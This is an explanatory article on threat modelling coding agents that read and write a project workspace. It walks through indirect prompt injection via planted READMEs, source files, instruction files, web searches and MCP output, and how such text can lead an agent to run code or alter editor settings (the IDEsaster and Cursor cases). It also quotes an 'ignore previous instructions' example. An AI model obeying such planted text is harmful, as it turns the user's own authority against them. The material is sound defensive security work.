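# Threat modelling for coding agents that read and write a project workspace

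## Coding agents, project workspaces and threat models

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools in a loop. The tools let it read and change files, search the project and run its tests. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot all work this way. An ordinary program called the harness builds the text that the model receives (the context), runs the tool calls and applies permissions. The agent works in a workspace, the project folder that it may read and write, including hidden and configuration files. The workspace is usually on the user's own host, meaning the machine and user account on which the agent runs.

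Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with it and what to do about it. The main worry with coding agents is that text planted by an outsider, or written by the agent in error, will run as a program with the user's authority.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a login module. Anthropic's developer documentation goes through a similar request turn by turn. The harness sends the model the user's request, a system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's developer) and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it and sends back the output, which lists three failures. The second reply requests the source code file and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. In the third reply, the model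 requests an edit and another test run, and this time all the tests pass. The fourth reply is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the loop stops.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions on the host. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each reply from the model in OpenAI's agent is either a final answer or a tool call, and that the harness appends the output of a call to the prompt before it queries the model again. Models keep no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the history each time. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same practice for Copilot. When the history grows too long, Codex and Claude Code replace older parts of it with a summary.

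The loop needs very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a research agent whose main loop takes up 18 of its 1,471 lines of Python. Ark solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks with a single attempt at each. Most of the complexity is in the parts around the loop, such as the code that assembles the context.

Many projects keep a plain-text file of conventions and build instructions for coding agents, which the harness copies into the context. Ark's system prompt includes an instruction to follow this file as local guidance, and Claude Code sends its equivalent file with every request. Some workspace text therefore reaches the model as instructions by design, so anyone who can edit the file can instruct the agent.

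### Approval prompts, allowlists and sandboxes

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could run from a terminal. Several controls limit this ability.

An approval prompt is a pause in which the harness shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Ark, for example, displays the proposed code change and the command that will apply it. An allowlist is a list of the commands, paths or hosts (here, machines on a network) that the harness permits without asking. A team might list its test command so that nobody has to approve it every time it runs. In Claude Code, a call to a tool that isn't on the allowlist goes on to the next permission check rather than being blocked, and a separate list blocks tools outright. When the harness refuses a call, the loop continues. The model receives a rejection message in place of the result and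 typically tries a different approach.

Anthropic warns in its sandboxing documentation that users who repeatedly click "approve" on prompts may pay less attention to what they are approving. Current versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without consulting the user. This demands less of the user's attention, but the classifier, like the user it replaces, can make mistakes.

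A sandbox works at a lower level, using operating-system limits on the files, network and programs a process can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing one. The sandbox's limits also apply to test runners and package managers that the agent starts.

A sandbox doesn't cover everything an agent does. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while its permission system controls the built-in tools for reading and editing files. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox applies to the agent's own shell tool, and tools from external servers must enforce their own limits. A threat model therefore needs to list which tools the sandbox covers, because saying that an agent "runs in a sandbox" is too vague.

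### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection uses inserted text to make a language model depart from what its developer or user asked for. NCC Group's *Exploring prompt injection attacks* dates the first report to May 2022, when Jon Cefalu disclosed the problem to OpenAI. Riley Goodside made it public that September, with an input that changed a model's expected behaviour.

David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, this is indirect prompt injection, meaning that someone placed instructions in material the system reads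 and the model followed them as if the user had given them. The candidate never had access to the system. The injection would have been direct if someone had typed the same sentence into the system's input box.

For a coding agent on a developer's own machine, indirect prompt injection matters more than direct injection, because the developer already has the permissions the agent uses. The injected instructions come from project files, web pages and tool output instead of a CV.

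SQL injection looks similar: text that a visitor types into a web form reaches the database as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark untrusted passages, or train a model to give priority to genuine instructions. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but they may never eliminate the problem as parameterised queries did. This argument rests on how models process text, not on a measured failure rate, but it supports the working assumption that some injections will succeed and that the limits on the damage therefore have to come from outside the model.

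David C prefers to think of the problem as a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff gave a compiler permission to write in its own system directory so that it could save statistics about its use. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

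The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the permission. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permissions, with no way to keep them separate. The paper's remedy is the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written the debugging output using only the capability the user had supplied.

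A coding agent is much like the compiler because it has the user's authority over the host while processing text from strangers. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". At worst, an injection therefore lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Code execution, and why the workspace makes it hard to contain

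Coding agents routinely run code, as users want them to. Code execution becomes a threat when instructions that someone other than the user chose, or that arose by mistake, run under the user's account. The operating system gives that code the same access as the user, which often includes other projects, saved passwords and the right to publish software. OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software security risks, includes "Unexpected Code Execution" in its list of risks for AI agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as agents generating or executing unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. This can happen without an attacker, for example when an agent misreads a request and writes a destructive clean-up script.

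A route is a chain of steps from something an adversary controls, or from an agent's mistake, to code running on the host. Some routes are short, such as when the model requests a harmful command and the harness runs it. A check on commands has a fair chance of catching that. The workspace opens longer routes, because the role of a file depends on which program opens it. An agent reads and edits a build script as text, but the build tool executes it. The same is true of test files and some editor settings. Conversely, the project's instruction file for agents guides the model but is inert text to a compiler.

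In Ark, for example, the model cannot choose a test command; the harness always starts the same test program. This is a sensible precaution, but the program executes the test code it finds in the project, so the project's files still determine what happens next. Valente claims only that the fixed command reduces risk. Ark also works on a temporary copy of the project, which protects the original files from the agent's edits but does not confine the tests, which run on the same host through the ordinary local shell.

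A sandbox restricts the agent's process, but it doesn't restrict a program outside the sandbox that later runs or takes instructions from a file the agent wrote. That program may start a day later, when the user opens the project in an editor. Anthropic's sandboxing documentation acknowledges that overly broad write access, for instance to shell configuration files, can lead to code execution in a different security context when another process uses what the agent wrote. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a partial remedy inside the workspace, where Codex by default keeps certain folders read-only, including the one that holds version-control data, while the agent may write to the rest. Such a list protects only the locations its developers anticipated, and each new tool a team adds to a project can bring configuration files that the list may not cover.

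### The vocabulary of threat modelling

*The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, by Shostack + Associates, defines a threat in technology as an action that can cause harm, although some security specialists use the word for the person behind the action. Adam Shostack, a consultant who previously worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined four questions between 2006 and 2014 that now organise most work in the field. His *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains the purpose of each question.

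To answer "What are we working on?", a team needs a shared picture of the system, which here means the harness, the workspace and the programs that use it. Shostack chose "working on" over "building" because "building" would bring in everything that already exists, including parts nobody plans to change. "What can go wrong?" is for listing threats, and its wording is plain enough for people without security training to answer. "What are we going to do about it?" allows a team to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. "Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the exercise found real problems and whether it was worth the effort. Open University's *What is Threat Modeling?* uses "good enough job" instead. Shostack grants that this suits beginners but objects that "good enough" is hard to judge over the long term.

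A few more terms help structure the answers. Assets are the things worth protecting, such as the key a developer uses to sign releases. A trust boundary is a line where data passes between parts of a system with different authority, such as the point where text from a public web page enters the agent's context. A data flow diagram shows processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them, for example an arrow from a public issue tracker to the harness and another from the harness to the workspace. Such diagrams are older than threat modelling, and Shostack accepts a whiteboard sketch or a sequence diagram if it answers the first question.

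Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six categories of threat, each violating a different security property. Later work has extended the categories for AI systems.

| Category | Property at stake | Illustration with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger's comment passes for an instruction from the project's maintainer |
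| Tampering | Integrity | The agent alters a build script that has nothing to do with its task |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | The logs leave open whether the user or the agent made a change |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A password from a settings file appears in a public bug report |
| Denial of service | Availability | The agent repeats a failing step until it has spent the team's budget |
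| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Text from an outsider leads to a program running under the user's account |

Analysts often apply STRIDE to one element of a diagram at a time, which suits threats confined to a single element. An attack that moves through a workspace crosses several elements, and each step may look like routine work. Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier popularised in the late 1990s, suit such chains better. The root is the attacker's goal, and the branches are ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives, while others count only in combination. If the root is "an outsider's code runs under the user's account", one branch might require both that the agent writes a file under an outsider's influence and that a program outside the sandbox later runs that file. Preventing either condition blocks that branch. Some versions of the method also score the branches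 so that a team can compare them.

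## Drawing the system: which programs read and write the project

A data flow diagram of a coding agent can start from a single request. Suppose a developer clones a public repository, copying the project and its history from a server to their own machine. The project is a small web application with a Python server and a JavaScript front end. The developer opens the folder in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's editor, turns on the sandbox for shell commands, and asks the editor's agent to fix a failing test. When the test passes, they commit the change and push it to the server, where an automated service tests it again.

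According to *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), any running code counts as a process in a data flow diagram, and external entities (outside parties) include people as well as code the team does not control.

A quick first diagram would probably leave out most of the programs that open the project's files in a day. It would show only the developer, the harness, the model and the workspace, which is an accurate description of the agent loop.

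### The programs around the agent

One way to find programs missing from the diagram is to list, for each kind of file in the workspace, which programs open it and whether opening it can run code.

The editor is the easiest program to overlook because it looks like the place where people work, not a program that itself acts on the project. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* lists several older features that can run project code without the user's explicit approval, including tasks, debugging, extensions and workspace settings. Tasks are saved commands defined in the repository, so everyone who clones the project receives them. Some workspace settings specify the path of a program for the editor to start, such as a style checker.

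Git, the version control system that records the project's history, can also run code. It starts small programs called hooks at points such as commit, checkout, merge and push, so code may run when the developer makes the final commit, after the agent has finished.

The Python half of the project uses pytest as its test runner. According to pytest's *Writing plugins*, it loads certain project files as plugins at startup, before it runs any tests, so someone who reads only the failing test hasn't seen everything that a test run will execute.

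The JavaScript half uses npm, a package manager that downloads the outside code a project depends on. The project's manifest file lists these dependencies and names scripts for stages such as installing, testing and publishing. npm's *scripts* recommends one of these scripts for build work such as compiling, and npm runs it during an ordinary local install. A developer who thinks they are only installing packages may therefore also start the build tool.

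npm used to run the dependencies' scripts automatically too. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that npm 12 no longer runs them unless the project explicitly allows it. The project keeps its allowlist in the manifest, so a workspace file now controls which dependencies' scripts can run and deserves its own place on the diagram.

Continuous integration is the automated service that builds and tests each pushed change, usually on another machine and with its own credentials. Other services write to the project from outside. For example, GitHub's Dependabot proposes dependency updates. GitHub now makes it wait until a release is at least three days old, so that people have time to notice a malicious one.

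Some data stores are outside the workspace. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that its agents can read every environment variable in the user's shell session except three named tokens. Environment variables are values that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords in them.

With these additions, the diagram for the failing test has the following parts.

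| Kind | Element | Part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Developer | Makes the request, approves some actions, commits the result |
| People | Outside contributors | Wrote much of the cloned project |
| Outside services | Model provider | Receives the context, returns text and tool calls |
| Outside services | Package registry | Supplies the dependencies |
| Processes | Harness | Edits files and starts shell commands |
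| Processes | Editor and extensions | Read settings and tasks, can start programs |
| Processes | Git | Records changes and runs hooks |
| Processes | Package manager and build tool | Run scripts named in the manifest |
| Processes | Test runner, started by the agent | Runs project code inside the sandbox |
| Processes | Test runner, started by the developer | Runs the same code outside the sandbox |
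| Processes | Continuous integration | Runs the pushed project on another machine |
| Stores | Source and test files | Hold the bug and its fix |
| Stores | Configuration files | Hold settings, tasks, the manifest and instructions for agents |
| Stores | Version-control data | Holds the history and the hooks |
| Stores | Home folder and environment variables | Hold credentials |
| Stores | Remote repository | Holds the copy that colleagues and services use |
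| Flows | Cloned files to harness to model | Outsiders' text enters the context |
| Flows | Model to harness to workspace | Tool calls become edits |
| Flows | Workspace to the other local programs | Files become settings or running code |
| Flows | Workspace to remote repository to continuous integration | The project leaves the host |
| Trust boundaries | Outsiders and the workspace | The developer crosses it by cloning and trusting the folder |
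| Trust boundaries | The sandbox and the rest of the host | Covers shell commands only |
| Trust boundaries | The host and outside services | Context goes out, replies and packages come in |
| Trust boundaries | The developer's account and continuous integration | The same files run with different credentials |

The test runner appears twice because its authority depends on who starts it. A run the developer starts from their own terminal is not sandboxed. The harness's commands run inside the sandbox, but its file edits happen outside it because Copilot's sandbox, like Claude Code's, does not cover the built-in file tools, as VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains.

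According to VS Code's security guidance, edits may already be on disk when the developer reviews them. The diagram should therefore show review after the write, not as a gate between the harness and the workspace. Another program may open the file before the developer reviews it.

### Placing the trust boundaries

VS Code asks users whether they trust workspaces, extension publishers, network destinations and MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. A new folder opens in Restricted Mode, which limits the features that can run project code and disables agents. The developer in the example must therefore trust the folder to use the agent, which also enables tasks, debugging and the full workspace settings. That decision also covers MCP servers configured inside the project, which can start without another prompt.

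VS Code advises checking a project's executable configuration before trusting it. This is good advice, but the check only covers the files as they stood at that moment, and the agent can change them afterwards. So in addition to the boundary the developer crosses once, on opening the folder, the diagram needs one between the harness and the configuration files that other programs act on.

Analysts often use trust boundaries to decide what to examine, so it matters where the boundaries are drawn. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) drew eight around the parts of a healthcare system, treated flows across them as possible attack paths and assumed that flows within them were secure. This saves a lot of work, but a team that applied the same rule to the failing test, with one boundary around the developer's machine, would never examine the path from the harness through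 a settings file to the editor.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of software development by plain-language request, organises its threat model by information, authority and autonomy. These categories are useful labels for the arrows in the diagram. For the arrow from the workspace to the editor, the information is a settings file that an outsider's text may have influenced, the authority is that of the user's account, and the autonomy is whatever the editor does with the file before anyone approves it.

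### IDEsaster and the missing editor

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed vulnerabilities that can arise when product teams leave the editor out of their threat models. The Hacker News reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 in six months of testing AI-equipped editors and coding assistants, and that 24 had received CVE identifiers (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws). The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk named the collection IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), a full-featured code editor.

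In these attacks, an indirect prompt injection redirected the model, the agent used tools that needed no approval, and an editor feature that was working as designed acted on the result. In some cases, a file the agent had written caused the editor to make a network request that leaked data. In others, the editor ran a program because the agent had changed the workspace's settings. Earlier attacks had mostly relied instead on a vulnerable tool or on changes to the agent's own configuration.

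Marzouk's explanation was that all AI editors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model". Vendors treated the IDE's features as safe because they had been there for years, and did not reconsider them once an agent could use them.

The Hacker News lists the same class of flaw under a separate identifier for each product, so the 30 vulnerabilities involve fewer than 30 distinct mechanisms. For a threat modeller, the repetition is arguably more informative than the total. Marzouk reported that several attack chains worked on every AI editor tested, as one would expect if many teams had started from similar editors and drawn similar diagrams.

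The claim about the vendors' reasoning is harder to establish because it infers what they had considered from how their products behaved. It is too strong for VS Code itself, since Microsoft's documentation names tasks and workspace settings as ways to run malicious code, and Workspace Trust exists to control them. In February 2026, Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended that design after the security company Jamf reported that attackers were planting harmful task files in repositories. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026), his position was that users had granted trust to untrusted code.

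Workspace Trust addresses the case where a person opens a stranger's project too readily. In Marzouk's case, the folder may have been trustworthy when the developer opened it, and the agent added the dangerous setting later. Workspace Trust prompts the user to decide whether to trust the project's authors, but the agent has since become one of them. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* acknowledges that an injected chat can expose access tokens or run code without the user's explicit consent. VS Code now offers an extra approval step for edits to sensitive files, although its guidance says this doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools.

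### Whether STRIDE is enough

Analysts who had included the editor in their diagram could have found Marzouk's problem with ordinary STRIDE. *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (2009) reproduces a standard mapping of threat categories to diagram elements, then adjusts it for its own system. Under the standard mapping, analysts check a process for all six threats and a data store for all but spoofing and elevation of privilege. They check a data flow for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity for spoofing and repudiation.

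In the failing-test example, the analyst can find two threats without using a category specific to AI. The settings file is a store, so the analyst asks who could tamper with it. The harness could, if text in the cloned project influenced it. The editor is a process, so the analyst asks whether something with less authority could use it to gain more, which is possible through the same settings file.

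Connecting the two answers is hard when the method examines one element at a time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a trial of STRIDE on a test system for electricity-grid measurement that reported the same limit. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, adds that STRIDE depends on the quality of the diagram and ignores who is acting and whether they had permission. The second weakness is serious for coding agents because the harness has permission to edit the workspace, so an edit that serves an attacker looks much like one the developer wanted.

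*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) kept the six categories unchanged and applied them to MCP systems, which it divided into five components, including the model and the tool server. The categories fitted well enough. But one component covers the whole application in which the model runs, so a diagram with these components would not show an editor's task runner and settings separately.

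*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting misleading material in what the model reads or remembers), unsafe tool use and subversion of the model's reasoning. *ASTRIDE* also automates the analysis. Several models trained to interpret images list threats from a picture of the system, and another model merges the lists.

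The evaluation tested the automation more than the category. Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 synthetic annotated diagrams and used two thirds of them for training. They report training curves and before-and-after examples, but no figures for how many threats the system missed or wrongly reported. In one example, a model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, and afterwards also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. The curves show signs of overfitting, which means the model may have learned its training examples too closely. A tool that works from a diagram also can't be expected to find an editor that the diagram leaves out.

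*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories and gives each a new meaning. (An older framework by Mauri and Damiani has the same name.) Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through repeated queries, and elevation of privilege becomes a bypass of the model's safety training. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the framework on one sandboxed chatbot, built on Llama-3-8b, that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. Fifty hostile prompts, each run three times, succeeded 80% of the time. After they cleaned the retrieved text and strengthened the chatbot's instructions, the success rate fell to 15%.

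That result shows that the defences helped this chatbot, but nobody tested whether the new meanings uncovered anything ordinary STRIDE would have missed. Replacing the original meanings could even do harm for a coding agent, because they cover threats that still apply. Altering a build script is tampering in the original sense, and a program running under the user's account is elevation of privilege in the original sense. A team can add prompt injection to its list of threats, but it should keep the original meanings too.

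### A trial on a working system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested three specialised methods on a small firm's system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports. A literature search in June 2025 returned 337 papers, of which eight described suitable methods. From these, the researchers chose AIaaS, which is based on STRIDE; ADMIn, which is organised around attacks on datasets, models and inputs; and ThreatFinderAI, which comes with a software tool. The system's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities, which would require 173 separate checks under the standard STRIDE mapping.

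The researchers compared the threats each method found with OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on language models, nine of which applied to the system. Together, the three methods covered four of the nine: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and excessive use of resources. AIaaS missed prompt injection. None of the three covered supply-chain weaknesses, improper handling of the model's output, or excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. These are among the most important risks for a coding agent because they concern the packages it installs and the programs that act on what it writes.

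The study's scope may explain part of the gap. The researchers wanted to focus on threats specific to generative AI, so they examined only four processes that it assisted and the flows into and out of them. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the same choice in the failing-test example would leave Git, the package manager and most of the editor out of the analysis.

Seven members of the firm's development team then read a summary of the results and rated each method. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every measure, including the effort required, even though the researchers had to redraw the system in its special notation and translate the findings back. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving human behaviour, such as accepting a model's output too readily. The ratings are first impressions from one team, whose members had not used the methods themselves.

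When asked what would make them adopt such a method, the developers named templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a connection to the ticketing system they already used. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team on its own would not have spotted data leaking through cloud services.

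## Stating who the adversary is and what is trusted

The diagram of the failing-test example shows where data goes. Before a team can search it for attack routes, the team has to decide which parts an adversary might control. For example, a contributor could have planted a file in the cloned project, or someone outside the project could have written a web page that the agent reads while looking up an error message. The team is choosing to trust any part it assumes the adversary can't control, and it probably won't look for attack routes there.

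### Four assumptions about the adversary

Four starting points recur in research papers, security advisories and vendors' own documents.

| Assumption | Trusted | Out of scope | Routes it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can plant files in the workspace | The harness, the network and the user's request | Hostile text from outside the project | An injection that arrives through a web search while the project itself is clean |
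| Someone only writes text that the agent reads | The project's existing settings and scripts | Malicious files already in the project | Code that the editor or harness starts before the model has read anything |
| An adversary fully controls the agent | The software that enforces the agent's limits | How the adversary gained control, and how often that happens | Code that starts without the agent, such as when the user opens the folder |
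| No adversary, only a mistaken agent | Everyone who supplied files, text or tools | Deliberate deception | Long chains whose steps someone has to fit together |

Planted files and planted text can both carry an indirect prompt injection, so they are easy to confuse. But a planted file may also be a setting that the editor applies or a script that it runs without involving a model.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks adversaries by what they can do. The weakest can post issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), code comments and web pages. A stronger one can also publish tools and extensions, and the strongest can also interfere with network traffic. None of them can reach the user's machine except through what the agent exposes. Read strictly, this limit excludes a malicious setting that takes effect when the developer opens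 the project folder, even though the weakest adversary could deliver one in a pull request.

Two accounts of a flaw that the security company Cato found in Cursor name different adversaries. In *DuneSlide*, Ravia (2026) describes an attacker who only writes text. The developer makes an innocent request, and the agent picks up hostile instructions from a web search or a connected tool. In CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-50548*, an entry published by Croatia's national computer emergency team, the attacker is "a malicious agent". Ravia's account helps a team find how hostile instructions can reach the agent, while CERT.hr's sets a standard for the sandbox, which must contain the agent whatever made it misbehave.

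If the team assumes that the adversary controls the agent, it doesn't have to estimate how often injections succeed. The assumption also fits David C's argument that some of them will. But it treats a model that resists nearly all injections the same as one that resists none, so it gives little help in deciding which routes matter most.

Anthropic's explanation of the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions lists four causes of dangerous actions: mistakes, overeager behaviour, prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Mistakes involve no adversary, as when an agent thinks that a shared resource is only for testing, or that someone else's branch (a separate line of work in version control) is its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and mistakes because internal testing had produced examples of both, though blocking a harmful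 action helps whatever the cause.

Mistakes seldom produce long routes to harm, because nobody is choosing the steps. A team that plans only for mistakes will therefore tend to focus on single destructive commands and may miss a route that depends on one particular value in a settings file.

### An experiment with planted files

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted instructions work. The adversary can write or rename files in a repository that the victim later opens, and might be a malicious maintainer, a contributor or someone who has compromised a dependency. The adversary can't change the agent's system prompt directly or intercept network traffic. The victim has already trusted the folder, so the agent can use some tools without asking again.

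The researchers compared text planted in three kinds of file: the project's instruction file for agents, the README (the project's main documentation page), and source code files at various depths in the folder tree. The text always told the agent to run a harmless script from the same repository. An attack counted as successful only if the script's output confirmed that it had run.

The experiments used one model and one harness, although the abstract refers to both in the plural. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to download, and the harness was opencode, an open-source program that the researchers set to run without supervision. Every session began with the same request to explain what the project did and how it was organised.

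The README experiment covered 1,261 sessions on 100 public projects in ten programming languages. Another model had scored each project for modularity, roughly the degree to which its logic is spread over many interacting parts. Attacks succeeded in 44.0% of sessions on the least modular projects, 34.4% in the middle group and 26.5% on the most modular. The agent opened the README in at least 86% of sessions in every group, so most of the difference came from how often it followed the instruction after reading it, which was 47.6% of the time in the least modular projects and 30.6% in the most modular.

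Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a low-effort defence, but their evidence is thin. They compared existing projects and did not restructure any. The part of the score that measures how code is divided among files did not significantly predict success. The strongest predictor was how far a project's behaviour depended on configuration files and environment variables. Encouraging more of those would be a questionable security measure, because other programs also read commands to run from configuration files.

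In source files, the success rate fell from 38% two folders below the top of the project to 24% at three and 8.5% at four, largely because the agent opened deep files less often. The low figure may not hold for other tasks, since an agent summarising a project has little reason to open deep files, but one fixing a bug in such a file would have to. Day and colleagues call the instruction file the most vulnerable of the three because the harness presents its contents as trusted instructions, but they give no success rate for it.

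They also tested a policy in the instruction file that told the agent not to run scripts it found in the repository. On a subset of ten projects, this defence cut the success rate of README attacks from 25.7% to 10.2%. They expect an adversary to get round it by rewording the attack. In this threat model, the adversary might also edit the policy itself.

The 25.7% baseline is uncertain. In a different experiment on the same ten projects, a plain instruction at the start of the README succeeded in at most 7% of sessions, and Day and colleagues do not explain the gap. The results are good evidence that a project's layout and the wording around an attack can change its success rate severalfold, but they are poor estimates of the risk to someone using Claude Code or Codex. They also cover only scripts that the agent ran itself, so an attack in which the agent writes a file that the editor later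 runs would need a separate test.

### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

Day and colleagues assume that the developer has already trusted the folder. Vendors use that trust decision to divide their responsibility from the user's. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder the first time they start it there. It applies some of a repository's settings only after the user says yes, and a few settings never take effect from a repository file. In an untrusted folder, the open-source editor Theia IDE disables its AI features and doesn't automatically start the MCP servers that the project defines.

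Few would dispute that a coding agent is vulnerable if it can run a project's code before the user has answered the trust prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a vulnerability that let Claude Code run a project's code before the user accepted the prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a later flaw that let a malicious repository avoid the prompt altogether.

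Even the wording of the warning has counted as a flaw. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), an early version of Claude Code's warning did not properly explain that accepting it would let the program execute files in the folder without further confirmation, and Anthropic rewrote it.

The disagreement is over what happens after the user accepts the trust prompt. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that four command-line agents could start project-defined MCP servers as soon as the user accepted. Those servers run outside any sandbox with the user's full access. Gemini CLI's prompt warned about the servers and named them. Cursor's warned about them without listing them, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only about trusting the folder. All four prompts defaulted to "yes".

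Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, saying that accepting the trust prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration. In a fuller reply quoted in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), the company explained that trust extends to content the user later brings into the folder, including other branches, as it does in VS Code, so the prompt is not meant to protect users from malicious changes to a repository they already trust.

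This position has a practical basis, because an agent that refused to run anything from a trusted project would be of little use, and asking the user again after every change would encourage careless approvals.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may choose where to draw the boundary, but objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. The current prompt says that Claude Code can read, edit and execute files "here", but a server that starts once the user accepts can read files anywhere in the user's account. Claude Code skips the prompt in continuous integration, where nobody is present to answer it. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers that a project defines, though some sessions skip that one too.

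Consent to trust a workspace means less when users can't use the product without it. Immersive Labs points out that a maintainer who declines can't use Claude Code on their own project. The security company Mindgard makes a similar point about Google's Antigravity, which requires a trusted workspace.

Immersive Labs objects that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone ever proposes for it. A maintainer may trust their own repository and, months later, check out a stranger's pull request to review it. The company suggests that when the user grants trust, the harness should take a fingerprint of each configuration file that can start code, then compare the fingerprints at every launch and ask again if one has changed. It concedes that some users would click through the new prompts and that an attacker already on the machine could tamper with the stored fingerprints.

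The proposed check would also catch the agent's own edits to the listed files, but only at the next launch. By then, an editor running alongside the agent might have acted on a changed file.

Cursor treated a related case as a flaw and fixed it in version 3.0.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48124* describes how the editor could run commands defined in a project's files without dedicated approval, whether the files came with the project or the agent had created them. Two vendors can thus disagree on how to treat project configuration that runs commands, so a team that uses both products needs to know each one's rule.

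### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

Cursor's position has shifted from report to report. According to Ravia, Cato reported two flaws on 19 February 2026, and Cursor rejected both four days later, saying that its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even standard, harmless ones. Cato argued that the flaws could be exploited during ordinary use, since the agent only had to read hostile text through such a server or a web search. Cato took the reports directly to Cursor's security team on 26 February, and the team reopened them. Cursor shipped both fixes in version 3.0 in April, and in June the flaws received CVE identifiers with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

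The original exclusion probably looked reasonable if "misuse" meant installing a malicious server. In Cato's scenario, the server was genuine and only the text passing through it was hostile. A threat model that lists MCP servers as trusted therefore has to specify whether that trust covers the program, the text it returns, or both.

A longer dispute concerned a malicious program placed in a repository, which Cursor on Windows would run when the user opened the folder. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* dates the first report to 15 December 2025 and complains that the flaw was still there more than six months later. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* explains why the company ruled the flaw outside its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Under what Cursor calls a "shared responsibility model", customers decide which repositories and tools to bring in, and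 Cursor supplies controls such as Workspace Trust. Cursor also said the flaw could be exploited only under narrow conditions, and apologised for not replying to Mindgard promptly.

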